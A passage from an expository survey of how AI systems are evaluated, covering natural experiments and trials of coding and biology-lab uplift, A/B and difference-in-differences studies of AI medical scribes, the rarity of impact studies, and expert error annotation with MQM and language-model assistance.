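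Sometimes an outside event changes which model people use, so researchers can compare models without running a trial. In June 2026 a US government directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 throughout. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes that entered a project within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

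That is weaker evidence against the benchmark than the title suggests. More than 90% of changes were already being merged within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of about 2,000 changes, developers had approved or merged their own proposals in 95% of merged cases, so the measure contains little information about quality.

Secrecy is harder for researchers to fix. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the assessors spent 11 weeks on internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, and estimated that models were improving at roughly twice the earlier pace (range 1.1 to 2.9 times). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. The assessors had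 negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether their findings depended on them, so readers can at least see where they have to take the conclusions on trust.

### Time, staff and money

The biology laboratory trial, in which access to models made no significant difference to whether novices completed the core tasks, shows how much time and money a large study can take. One of the people who ran it reports in an essay published by METR that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

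The essay compares the trial's cost with that of two biology benchmarks, an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The trial cost nearly five times as much as VCT and about two thirds as much as LAB-Bench. A developer can rerun a benchmark on the next model for very little, while a new trial needs new participants. But models now tend to beat such benchmarks within months, and a benchmark meant mainly to show that models are still worse than experts then has to be replaced, which brings the yearly costs of the two methods closer together.

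According to the essay, finding staff is a bigger barrier than finding money, especially people good at running operations. The team had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants, though much of this work should be quicker next time. The essay also argues that adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place. That is true if participants can choose freely among several models, as they did in this trial, but then nobody can tell which model helped. Testing each added model separately would require another group of participants, and groups of about 77 were already too small to detect modest effects.

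Stricter standards of evidence make trials even slower. Kelly and colleagues want new causal claims to meet a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. For the hospital, this raises the number of patients from about 1,770 to 3,000 per group and adds nearly four months of enrolment.

Better AI also makes it more expensive to compare doing a task with AI to doing it without. At a wage of $50 an hour, a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without costs $100 with AI and $1,000 without. METR expects that such trials may become increasingly expensive for this reason.

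### Trials twice a year to check benchmarks

AI companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so they can't run a long trial for every model. The essay published by METR proposes that companies keep running benchmarks on every model, while a separate team runs a thorough trial about every six months. If benchmark scores rose sharply between two trials but people using the models did no better in the second, evaluators would know to discount the scores. AI companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials.

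The biology trial is a good argument for this, because its surprising result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. It also settled a dispute about how well novices do without AI. About 6.6% completed the core tasks, which gives future trials a baseline.

In such a series, a trial starting from a baseline of 6.6% would need about 80 people per group, close to the size of the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a rise of 5 points, it would need about 515 per group. Trials close to the original's size could therefore detect a large jump in what models let novices do, but they would probably miss a gradual increase until it had added up over several rounds.

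Two trials a year would also take a long time to validate a benchmark statistically. After two years there would be only four results to compare with the benchmark scores, each with a wide margin of error. Pooling results from individual steps would help, as would the continuous trial the essay suggests, in which new participants keep joining and use whichever models are current.

The essay limits the proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse. If a trial shows that a model on the company's own servers is more dangerous than its benchmark scores implied, the company can tighten the safeguards, but it can't do so once people have downloaded the model. The delay must also be tolerable. Six months of exposure might be acceptable for a small risk but not for a catastrophic one. Since safeguards themselves take months to build, the author wants companies to have them ready before a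 trial shows they are needed. With those limits, the proposal seems sensible, and $3.8 million a year for two trials is small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

### Whether trials understate or overstate real effects

Several of these problems make AI look less useful than it is. The most enthusiastic users refuse to take part, participants withhold the tasks best suited to AI, and people in the comparison group find their own AI tools. Participants may also need more time than a trial allows to learn what a model can do, and other companies may take months to build good tools around it. In studies of misuse, researchers can test only a few routes to a harmful goal, so finding no benefit on one route does not rule out a benefit on others.

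Other problems can exaggerate the benefit of AI. Researchers can't hide from participants whether they have AI, and a developer who resents working without it may work more slowly. Time savings can also exaggerate the value of what people produce. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the rest of the week's work, the speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times. But without AI this person would probably never have built the website, and they may not gain much from having it.

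Gains on single tasks can also disappear at later stages of the work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes. A trial that timed only the writing of the code would miss this extra work. In Anthropic's trial, the social scientists with Claude Code had started 14% more empirical projects after six months but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is short for a research paper, so some of the extra projects may still lead to one.

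METR's late-2025 trial probably understates how much time AI saved its developers, because the people and tasks it lost were those AI would have helped most. This doesn't show that their employers or users gained more than the trial suggests. The hospital is in a better position because it plans to count patients who recover safely at home, so its result won't include any benefit of the advice that is lost before recovery. Its main risk is that the comparison group will use other chatbots. If the trial finds no difference, the hospital should check how many of that group used them before concluding that the advice itself is useless.

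## A/B tests, before-and-after studies and observational studies

When a system is already in use, researchers can often measure its effect from records the organisation keeps anyway. The difficulty is working out what would have happened without the system.

### A/B tests

In an A/B test, a website randomly shows each visitor either the current version of something (A) or a new one (B) and records what the visitor does. This is a randomised trial whose participants usually don't know they are in it.

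*Measuring the behavioral impact of machine translation quality improvements with A/B testing* (Russell and Gillespie, 2016) describes a test at Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. Etsy used a general-purpose translation system, which translated "clutch" as a car part when sellers nearly always meant a handbag. Russell and Gillespie trained more than a dozen custom English-to-French systems on Etsy's own listings and kept the three with the highest BLEU scores. These scored 46.9, 48.2 and 50.4 out of 100, compared with 38.3 for the general system.

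They then asked bilingual crowdworkers to compare each custom system with the general one. The workers clearly preferred only one custom system, the one with the lowest BLEU score, by 203 votes to 150. The one with the highest score lost by 85 votes to 71, which could easily be chance. Russell and Gillespie therefore chose the lowest-scoring of the three for the A/B test.

For 66 days, software used each visitor's browser ID to assign them to a group, so returning visitors saw the same version. Of the 88,106 visitors, 43,306 got the general translation system and 44,800 got the custom one. The share of visits with a purchase was 8.7% higher with custom translation (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 14.8%). Visitors in that group also viewed 3.4% more pages and were 2.9% more likely to put something in their basket.

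These are relative increases, and Etsy kept the underlying rates private. The width of the confidence interval implies that at most about 5% of visits ended in a purchase, so the gain was probably less than half a percentage point. The group sizes also differed by 1,494 people, a gap that would arise by chance about once in two million tests if Etsy meant to split visitors evenly. The paper doesn't give the intended split, so the gap may be harmless, but it can also mean that the software lost or miscounted visitors in one group.

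The more common problem with A/B tests is that companies choose outcomes that matter to them. Etsy's customers probably benefited from a translation that told them a clutch was a handbag. But a translation that made every product sound better than it was would also increase purchases, and the shop would notice the harm only if it counted returns and complaints. Page views are even harder to interpret, because people look at more pages both when they are enjoying themselves and when they can't find what they want.

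Reiter's *Examples of evaluating real-world impact* describes another A/B test, in which a new way of selecting bids for search advertisements raised revenue by 1%. This result doesn't show whether the people searching were better off. In a test of software that matches addresses to locations, the company reported 8.8% fewer delivery defects, which benefits customers as well as the company.

A supplier of medical chatbots might similarly count how many messages patients send or how often they return. But a patient who gets good advice and recovers may send few messages and not return. A hospital that A/B tests two versions of a chatbot should count safe recoveries, as it would in a clinical trial.

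### Before-and-after studies

In a before-and-after study, researchers measure an outcome, introduce the system, and measure the outcome again. Moramarco (2024) used this design to study consultation summaries, first calculating how long 20 clinicians took to write summaries by hand, then timing the same clinicians over seven months as they edited computer-generated drafts. Editing was 9% faster than writing. Moramarco also checked 20 summaries of each kind and found slightly fewer mistakes in the edited ones, though samples this small could reveal only a large difference.

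A 9% saving on a note that takes five minutes to write is 27 seconds, and Reiter doubts that this would justify the tool's cost. A study of output quality alone would not have measured the time saved.

The weakness of the design is that other things change too. Suppose doctors at one clinic spend 10 minutes on each note before a new tool arrives and 8 minutes afterwards. The tool seems to save 2 minutes. But at a similar clinic without the tool, note time falls from 10 minutes to 9 over the same period, perhaps because both clinics simplified their forms. Researchers can subtract this background change, a method called difference-in-differences:

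$$\text{effect} = (8 - 10) - (9 - 10) = -1 \text{ minute}$$

The tool's estimated saving is therefore 1 minute, half the before-and-after estimate. The calculation assumes that, without the tool, note time would have changed by the same amount at both clinics. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the clinics followed similar trends before the tool arrived. That check won't reveal a later change that affected only one clinic, such as a new manager who wants shorter notes.

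### AI note-taking tools

Researchers have used all of these designs to study ambient scribes, tools that record the conversation between a clinician and a patient and draft the medical note, which the clinician then corrects.

In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025) gave 46 clinicians an ambient scribe called DAX Copilot and compared five weeks of use with the previous nine months. Time spent on notes fell by 20.4%, from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment. Other researchers often quote this percentage, but the estimated reduction was 15.2% after Duggan and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as specialty and workload.

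Even 15.2% is probably too high for clinicians in general. All the participants had opted in, and the main analysis left out weeks in which a clinician didn't use the scribe, so clinicians who gave up on it dropped out of the estimate. Opinions were also divided, despite the time saving. Of the 37 clinicians who answered the final survey, 13 were keen to recommend the scribe and 13 gave it scores that survey researchers class as negative.

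Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, tested the same product in a randomised trial. For two months, 238 physicians used either DAX, or a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Compared with the control group, Nabla reduced time on notes by 9.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX reduced it by 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase.

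The control group shows how large a background trend can be. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, average time per note fell by 41 seconds from 4 minutes 30 seconds with the AI scribe Nabla, but also fell by 18 seconds in the control group. A before-and-after study of the Nabla group would have reported a 15% saving, though over 40% of that saving would probably have happened without Nabla.

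Background trends can also hide a benefit. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) applied difference-in-differences to 8,581 clinicians at five American health systems, of whom 1,809 received a scribe. Documentation time fell by about 7 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient care among clinicians who got scribes, and rose by about 7 minutes among the others. These raw figures are rough because the "after" period began for everyone at an institution when its first clinician got a scribe. In the full analysis, which used each clinician's own start date, the estimated saving was 16 minutes, or about 10%. Clinicians with scribes also saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

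The two groups had followed broadly similar trends beforehand, which supports the method. But clinicians at four of the five institutions chose whether to have a scribe, and those who expected to benefit were presumably more likely to choose one. Difference-in-differences accounts for some clinicians always writing notes slowly, but it can't show how much a scribe would help those who don't want one.

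*Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* also compared clinicians who used a scribe with clinicians who didn't, giving more weight to the non-users who most resembled the users.

| Study | What researchers compared | Change in time on notes |
|---|---|---|
| Duggan and colleagues, DAX | The same clinicians before and after | −20.4% (−15.2% adjusted) |
| *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* | Users and similar non-users | −15.9% |
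| Rotenstein and colleagues, several scribes | Changes among adopters and non-adopters | −10% |
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | Randomised groups | −9.5% |
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX | Randomised groups | −1.7% (not significant) |

In these studies, the time savings shrink as the comparison gets stricter. Low use probably also contributes, because physicians in the randomised trial used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If DAX cut note time by 15% in those visits and had no effect on the others, the average would fall by 5%, which is well inside the trial's confidence interval. DAX could therefore be quite useful to people who like it and still save a health system very little time. The trial is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy a licence for every doctor.

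Other trials don't all fit the pattern. In one at the University of Wisconsin, clinicians spent 0.36 fewer hours (about 22 minutes) a day on documentation, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. They saved more time than Rotenstein and colleagues found, but the trial had only 66 participants. In *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging*, Kakaday, Herrera and colleagues (2025) asked 25 volunteers to use DAX. With so few people, even a 35% fall in typical note length was not statistically significant.

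It is also unclear what these studies timed. Region Örebro län's *A Systematic Review Comparing Ambient Scribes and Conventional Documentation Methods* (2026), which seems to cover the trial of DAX and Nabla, found no study whose note times included editing the AI's draft before signing it off. If so, some of the reported saving may be editing time that the studies left out. Moramarco's 9% looks more impressive by comparison, because Moramarco timed the editing.

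*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* used observers instead of computer logs. They watched nine clinicians through 169 consultations and found that documentation took 15% less time with a scribe. The clinicians knew they were being watched, but this is still useful evidence that the savings are not just a product of the logs. A Swedish study, *Evaluation of an AI medical scribe after 236153 notes*, reports a 29% saving, but it relies on clinicians' memories of how long notes used to take. It also includes only people who had used the scribe for at least three months and created more than 100 notes with it.

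Combining many such studies doesn't remove a bias they share. *Application of artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reviewed 23 studies of AI for clinical notes, 11 of them before-and-after studies and none randomised. It found a moderate average benefit, but if most of the studies recruited enthusiasts, that average will be too high.

### Observational studies

If a system does something that nobody did before, there may be no earlier figure to compare it with. Researchers can then only report what happens when people use it, which Reiter calls an observational study. (In medicine the term is broader and covers any study in which researchers don't decide who gets the treatment.)

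Nygaard and colleagues (2024) built a system that alerts credit officers to news about companies that have borrowed money. People sorted 3,500 of its alerts into categories such as new information, already known and irrelevant. They classified 23% as new information, so officers had to dismiss more than three alerts for each useful one.

This result is hard to judge, because an officer might have read the same news elsewhere the next day, and new information doesn't necessarily change a decision about a loan. The sample also contains only alerts that the system sent, so it can't show how much important news the system missed. The bank could learn more by holding back a random sample of alerts for a few days and checking how many of the stories its officers found on their own. One strength of the study is its three years of data, since most impact evaluations cover a few weeks or months.

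A 2020 study of software that searched patients' notes for signs of Covid reported that the software had identified 6,360 people with the disease. We don't know how many of them doctors would have found without it.

The hospital could make the same mistake by checking only the patients its system sent to the emergency department. If most of them needed to be there, the system would look safe, even if it had told other seriously ill people to stay at home. The hospital would also have to follow up a sample of the patients the system reassured.

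If people choose whether to use a system, comparing users with non-users isn't enough to measure its effect. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors spent 173 seconds per visit on documentation during their shift when they used a scribe and 254 seconds when they didn't. After adjusting for factors such as the urgency of the case, the researchers estimated a time saving of 28%. But if doctors tended to use the scribe for simpler conversations, part of the gap would have existed anyway. Adjusting for urgency may not fully correct for this, because urgency is only a rough guide to how complicated a conversation is.

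### How rare impact studies are

Reiter searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, to find out how often researchers publish impact evaluations. Reiter began by reading the abstracts of all 122 papers in the industry track of a large 2024 conference, then read the full paper if the abstract suggested an impact study. Ten papers contained one. The best search terms for finding these ten were "A/B test" and "deployed", but they appeared in the titles or abstracts of only six.

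Reiter then searched the titles and abstracts of all 105,850 papers in the archive for these terms and three others, such as "clinical trial". The search found 537 papers, of which 41 had numerical data on impact. The four industry papers that the search had missed bring the total to 45, or 0.04% of the archive. Of these, 37 were A/B tests, six were observational studies, one was a before-and-after study, and one was the trial of letters to smokers.

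Reiter's best estimate of the true share, which involves some judgement, is 0.1%, with a likely range of 0.05% to 0.2%. If the search terms find 60% of impact studies, as they did in the industry track, the archive should contain about 68, or 0.06%. But the 60% comes from only ten papers, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which would put the share between 0.04% and 0.15%. Reiter also chose the terms because they matched those ten papers, so they probably work less well on the rest of the archive, which is a reason to estimate more than 0.06%, as Reiter did.

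The share is also probably higher among recent papers, since the archive goes back decades. At the 2024 conference as a whole, Reiter knew of 11 impact studies in about 3,000 papers, or 0.37%, which is still very low.

The bigger limitation is that Reiter searched only the language-processing literature. Most of the research on AI scribes appeared in medical journals, so it would not count. Reiter chose this scope to learn what researchers in that field care about, but 0.1% is therefore not an estimate of how often *anyone* measures the impact of these systems.

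Papers with impact data often described it only briefly. Only 14 of the 45 gave the impact study at least half a page and one table or figure. The paper on matching addresses described its metric evaluation in detail but covered the A/B test in a few sentences. Another paper claimed that processing time fell by over 60% without explaining the calculation.

### Why researchers rarely measure impact

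A university researcher who wants to measure impact needs a partner willing to try an unproven system on its customers or patients. Companies can use their own customers, which may be why 71% of the studies that Reiter found came from industry tracks. Someone who assesses AI systems for part of the UK's National Health Service told Reiter that the lack of proper trials is a major barrier to adopting these systems. But researchers can't measure how a system performs in routine care until a health service agrees to use it.

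The Wisconsin trial offers one way round this. The researchers worked inside their own health system and published their procedures as *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025), which other hospitals can use for free. Afshar and Baumann (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital and a public grant paid for the work, including the software licences, and that the supplier contributed nothing. A supplier that isn't paying for a study has less power over what the researchers publish.

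Permission to publish is harder to get when the data belong to a company. Etsy allowed Russell and Gillespie to report percentage changes but not the rates behind them. A company can also run dozens of A/B tests and publish only the few that went well, so the published gains are probably larger than typical ones. Reiter regards companies' white papers and case studies as marketing and asks for more honest retrospectives, which examine why a product succeeded or failed. Registering A/B tests before they start, as medical researchers do with trials, would help readers see how many produced no improvement.

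Researchers also have little to gain from an impact study, which can take months and find nothing. Reiter blames a research culture that expects every system to run on the same test set, which is rarely possible when each system has different users. Many researchers have told Reiter they don't know how to evaluate impact. Reiter suggests tutorials, special conference tracks, and grants that require an impact study.

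The grants and conference tracks seem more promising than the tutorials. The team that matched addresses knew how to run an A/B test and had good results, so lack of knowledge can't explain why they gave the results only a few sentences. They probably expected reviewers to care more about the metrics.

A reader of Reiter's blog defended metrics as a cheap substitute for impact studies. Reiter replied that nobody knows how good a substitute they are, because so few people have measured real impact. The evidence from artificial settings isn't encouraging. When Moramarco and colleagues compared metrics with the time doctors took to correct summaries of mock consultations, none predicted that time well. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did best, ahead of more sophisticated metrics.

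Companies that regularly run A/B tests are in a good position to find out which metrics predict users' behaviour. Each test could measure the change in both a metric and users' behaviour, and a few dozen tests would give a fair idea of which metrics to trust. Etsy's single test can't do that. Russell and Gillespie never tested the system with the highest BLEU score on customers, so we don't know whether it would have led to fewer handbag sales.

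## Expert marking of errors in generated text

Researchers usually have people judge generated texts by rating or ranking them. Both methods are quick and work well when some texts are obviously bad. But most current systems write fluently, and a reader in a hurry may give nearly every text a high score.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, showed how much such ratings can miss. They had crowdworkers rate each sentence of ten English-to-German translations of the same news articles, three by people and seven by machines, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The ten average scores ranged from 4.85 to 5.31. When professional translators used the same scale, the averages were spread four times as widely, from 3.32 to 5.16. For Chinese to English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine first and one of the two human translators seventh out of ten, while the professionals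 ranked both humans above every machine.

Who does the rating is therefore part of the problem, but even an expert's score doesn't show what is wrong with a text. Reiter showed a doctor a health-related answer from a paper by Google researchers, who had presumably chosen it as a good example. The doctor was horrified and said she would never say this to a patient. A score of 1 out of 5 would have recorded her disapproval, but a developer would need to know which sentence caused it.

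### Marking factual errors

In error annotation, people mark each mistake in a text instead of giving the whole text a score. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) introduced a protocol for annotating computer-written basketball game reports of about 300 words. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) extended it.

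The first step is to decide what counts as an error. Thomson and Reiter count a statement as wrong only if it is false in the real world, so a lucky guess is not an error. They sort errors into six types: wrong names, wrong numbers, wrong words, misleading context, statements that nobody can check, and anything else. "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" is a context error if Thomas did score 15 points but the passage implies that he played for the other team. Thomson and Reiter also tried more linguistic categories, but some annotators struggled to understand them.

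Written guidelines explain how to mark ambiguous errors. For example, if a report says that Lou Williams scored 30 points and had six rebounds, but those are Solomon Hill's figures, an annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Under the guidelines, annotators should choose the version with fewer errors, which here means marking the name.

Next, the researchers recruit and test annotators. Thomson and Reiter used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and required candidates to find at least 70% of the known errors in a trial text. Of the 18 candidates, ten made no effort, four failed, and one passed but did no further work. The other three, who all regularly watched or played basketball, each marked every report.

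Finally, a curator compares the three versions and keeps the errors that at least two annotators marked. In 21 reports, this gave 418 errors, including 184 wrong numbers and 105 wrong names. Annotators largely agreed on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.79 after the researchers had corrected marks that broke the guidelines, but all three agreed on only 57% of the errors. When one annotator differed from the other two, that annotator had usually marked nothing, and in most of these cases had probably missed the error.

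Majority voting filters out false alarms but also discards some real errors. If each of three annotators has an independent 80% chance of noticing an error, about 10% of errors will get fewer than two votes. In the 2023 study, which covered 90 reports, later checks found that 92% to 98% of each annotator's marks were valid, although three of the four checkers were the original annotators. So if only one doctor marks an error in the hospital's system, someone should check the mark before discarding it.

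Researchers have used the protocol to test cheaper evaluation methods. One automatic metric had given systems that generate basketball reports accuracy scores above 90%, but Thomson and Reiter found that it detected only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) applied a similar error-marking scheme to weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports written by language models.

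### Weighting errors by severity

A simple count of errors treats a misspelt name and a wrong drug dose alike. Translation researchers address this with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from European projects that ran between 2012 and 2018. Annotators highlight each error and give it a category, such as accuracy or terminology, and a severity. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a minor error scores 1, or 0.1 if it is a punctuation error. A major error scores 5, and a passage too garbled to analyse scores 25.

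Suppose one of the hospital system's answers contains five spelling mistakes, while another has none but gives the wrong dose. Both score 5, although only the wrong dose could hurt somebody. The hospital therefore needs to see the number of errors of each type and severity as well as the total score. Otherwise, it might not notice that a new version scores better because it makes fewer spelling mistakes, even though it gives more wrong doses.

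The weights can also decide which system scores better. Suppose system A averages one major and two minor errors per answer, and system B averages eight minor ones. If a major error counts 5 and a minor error 1, A has the better (lower) score, 7 against 8. If a major error counts 10, B wins, 8 against 12. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping rankings stable and telling systems apart, not because it reflected how much harm errors do. They also dropped the "critical" level that many versions of MQM include, because what is critical depends on the context, but a hospital should restore it.

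Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM separates similar systems better than ratings do, even when professionals give the ratings. Two of their Chinese-to-English systems scored 3.99 and 3.95 on the rating scale, but 5.19 and 5.48 on MQM. The larger difference on MQM is weaker evidence than it looks, because MQM scores are more spread out in general. As a share of the gap between the best and worst machine systems, the difference is 29% on the rating scale and 35% on MQM. The two methods also ranked the systems in much the same order. A better reason to mark errors is that the marks show developers what to fix.

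MQM is still in use. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, had professionals apply it to translations across 70 language pairs. WMT, an annual translation competition, has also used a simpler scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark errors as major or minor without categorising them, then give an overall score themselves instead of using a formula.

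### Studying why texts fail

In qualitative error analysis, researchers run an ordinary evaluation, pick out cases that went badly, and study them to find the causes. Reiter's *Qualitative evaluation* gives the example of BT45, a Babytalk program that wrote short summaries of patient data to help clinicians decide what to do. The summaries were less effective than the researchers had hoped. In the cases where BT45 did poorly, they found problems with the narrative, such as a poor overview of the data over the longer term. Someone checking facts could easily miss this, because every sentence in such a summary can be true.

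Some errors are caused by gaps in the input. Thomson and Reiter noticed that systems that summarize basketball games often invented half-time scores. The input gave the points for each quarter and for the whole game, but not for each half, so adding half-time totals might prevent many of these errors.

An explanation found this way is only a hypothesis. BT45 might have done badly on some cases because those babies had unusually complicated records. To test an explanation, researchers can look for the same fault in cases that went well, then fix the fault and repeat the evaluation.

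In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output* (2021), Emiel van Miltenburg and colleagues argued that researchers seriously under-report the kinds of mistakes their systems make. Readers therefore see a system's score without learning its weaknesses.

### Cost and disagreement

Marking one basketball report took each annotator about 25 minutes. Using three annotators per report cost about $30 in pay and fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time. If the hospital had three doctors mark 200 answers of the same length, they would need 250 hours in total. At $100 an hour, that would cost $25,000, not including time spent settling disagreements.

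Comparing similar systems can take far more text. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking would need about 950 marked segments per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. With a fixed budget, they got more accurate rankings by marking three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than by marking longer passages from fewer.

Cheaper annotation can be much less accurate. Kasner and colleagues' crowdworkers had also passed a qualification test, but they spent only about two minutes on each text, at a cost of 50 cents. Of the 108 marks the researchers checked, 45% were fully correct, and another 16% identified a real problem but had the wrong category. Thomson and Reiter's annotators spent over four times as long per word, which probably explains some of the difference in quality. The errors of newer systems may also be harder to spot.

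Even professionals often disagree about errors. Almaghout and colleagues examined translations that professionals had marked three times, and measured how often two people's marks overlapped. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score was only 0.51, and for identifying passages with no errors it was 0.10. Most of the passages were long, so one person could easily consider an imperfection trivial while another marked it as a minor error.

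Some annotators are also much stricter than others. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English data, the strictest gave 79% more error points than the most lenient, while the worst machine system received only 16% more than the best. If different people had marked different systems, the choice of annotators could have decided the ranking. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by having each annotator mark all ten versions of the same documents.

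*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) tested another remedy, which is to show annotators two systems' translations side by side while they mark errors. According to Almaghout and colleagues' summary, this made annotators more consistent and better at recognising when two translations were equally good.

### Omissions

Medical advice has no original to compare it with, so if the hospital's system fails to tell a patient with a severe headache to seek emergency care, experts have no words to highlight. Translators can mark the part of the original that is missing from a translation, though they agree poorly about this too (0.36 on the same scale).

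Thomson and colleagues exclude omissions from their protocol. A 300-word report can't include every figure from a game, so they treat the choice of content separately from accuracy. That is reasonable for basketball, but in medicine an omission may be the most dangerous error in the text.

The hospital's doctors could list what a good answer must contain before they see the system's answer, and then count the missing points. The Pyramid method, long used in text summarisation research, similarly checks whether a summary contains the expected content. This approach doesn't find mistakes in content that nobody expected, so the hospital would also need to mark errors.

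### Evaluations that nobody can repeat

In 2023, Belz and colleagues described a "reproducibility crisis" in human evaluation. Citing their work, Reiter says that many experiments can't be replicated, partly because the original researchers don't support replication attempts. When Reiter asked people involved in ReproHum, a project on repeating human evaluations, what affects reproducibility, by far the most common answer was the guidelines and training that participants receive. These are only opinions, but they are plausible, because two groups who mark the same text will get different totals if only one has been told to count a wrong name as one error instead of two.

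Shared guidelines don't always produce consistent annotations. Almaghout and colleagues commissioned two rounds of annotation under the same instructions, and for English to Hindi and English to Thai the agreement between rounds was close to zero or negative. A language model's annotations matched one round much better than the other. This suggests a problem with the other round, though the model may instead have made the same mistakes as the annotators it matched more closely. Researchers can treat such a gap as a reason to investigate, but they shouldn't use the model to decide which group was right.

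### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

A crowdworker can now paste a text into a chatbot and submit its answer. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) looked for this in three studies with 928 participants on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They recorded keystrokes and flagged anyone who pasted text or typed far too little for the length of their answer. Although the studies had measures to deter cheating, about 9% of participants submitted answers that seemed to come from AI or another outside source. In simulations, this much undetected cheating shrank measured effects by 10% and raised the number of participants needed by up to 30%.

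These were psychology studies, so the rate of cheating could be quite different among people who mark errors. Cheating would also be harder to detect, because annotators mostly highlight words and type very little. Ordinary quality checks may not help either. Thomson and colleagues planted 355 simple errors in 40 human-written reports to keep annotators alert, and at least two annotators found 94% of them. Today a chatbot would probably find most such errors. In Asher and colleagues' studies, the cheaters outperformed honest participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so removing the worst performers could increase the share of cheaters.

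Crowdworkers may use language models to produce their labels. Researchers who validate a model judge against those labels would then unknowingly be comparing one model with another, and would overstate the judge's agreement with humans. The safest remedy is to employ people the researchers know and can supervise. Thomson and Reiter had already recommended hiring annotators for specialised subjects such as medicine, because crowdworkers lack the necessary knowledge.

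### Help from language models

A model can also mark errors openly. Marking 1,000 of Kasner and colleagues' texts cost $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini and $500 with crowdworkers. Across six models, 49.5% of the marks were fully correct, compared with 45% of the crowdworkers' marks. The comparison is rough because the models' figure includes a second task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles. It also doesn't show how many errors the models missed.

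Models agreed with professional translators less than the professionals agreed with one another. In Almaghout and colleagues' MQM test, four models scored 0.39 to 0.44 for overlap with human marks, compared with 0.51 between humans, and did particularly badly on minor errors. About 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, which the human annotators easily recognized and scored zero, as instructed. The models rated these translations highly because the meaning was accurate. Stronger models than these four are now available and may do better.

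Having a program suggest errors and a person check them seems more promising. *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation* (Reiter and Thomson, 2020) proposed a competition to find the basketball errors more cheaply. In the winning entry, software highlighted likely errors and a human annotator decided which were real. This found 84% of the errors on the agreed list, and 88% of its marks were right. The software alone found 50%, and only a third of its marks were right. The combination was about as thorough as single annotators working without help, who had found 82% to 87%.

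Almaghout and colleagues describe two more recent studies of translation. In one, annotators with AI suggestions marked 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 without them. In the other, correcting a model's marks took up to 12% less time than starting from scratch. The rise from 0.5 to 1.6 is hard to interpret because annotators may have found errors they would otherwise have missed, or accepted doubtful suggestions. Researchers could plant errors and false suggestions to help determine which happened.

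The first study also cut costs by 24% by showing people only the segments in which the AI found errors. For a hospital this is the riskiest shortcut, because no doctor would see the errors the AI missed. In the basketball competition, 84 of the 622 errors were missed by all three fully automatic entries, and most of these involved complicated statements, such as comparisons between teams. If the hospital does this, its doctors should still mark a random sample of the answers the AI passed.

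## Interviews, focus groups and close reading of transcripts

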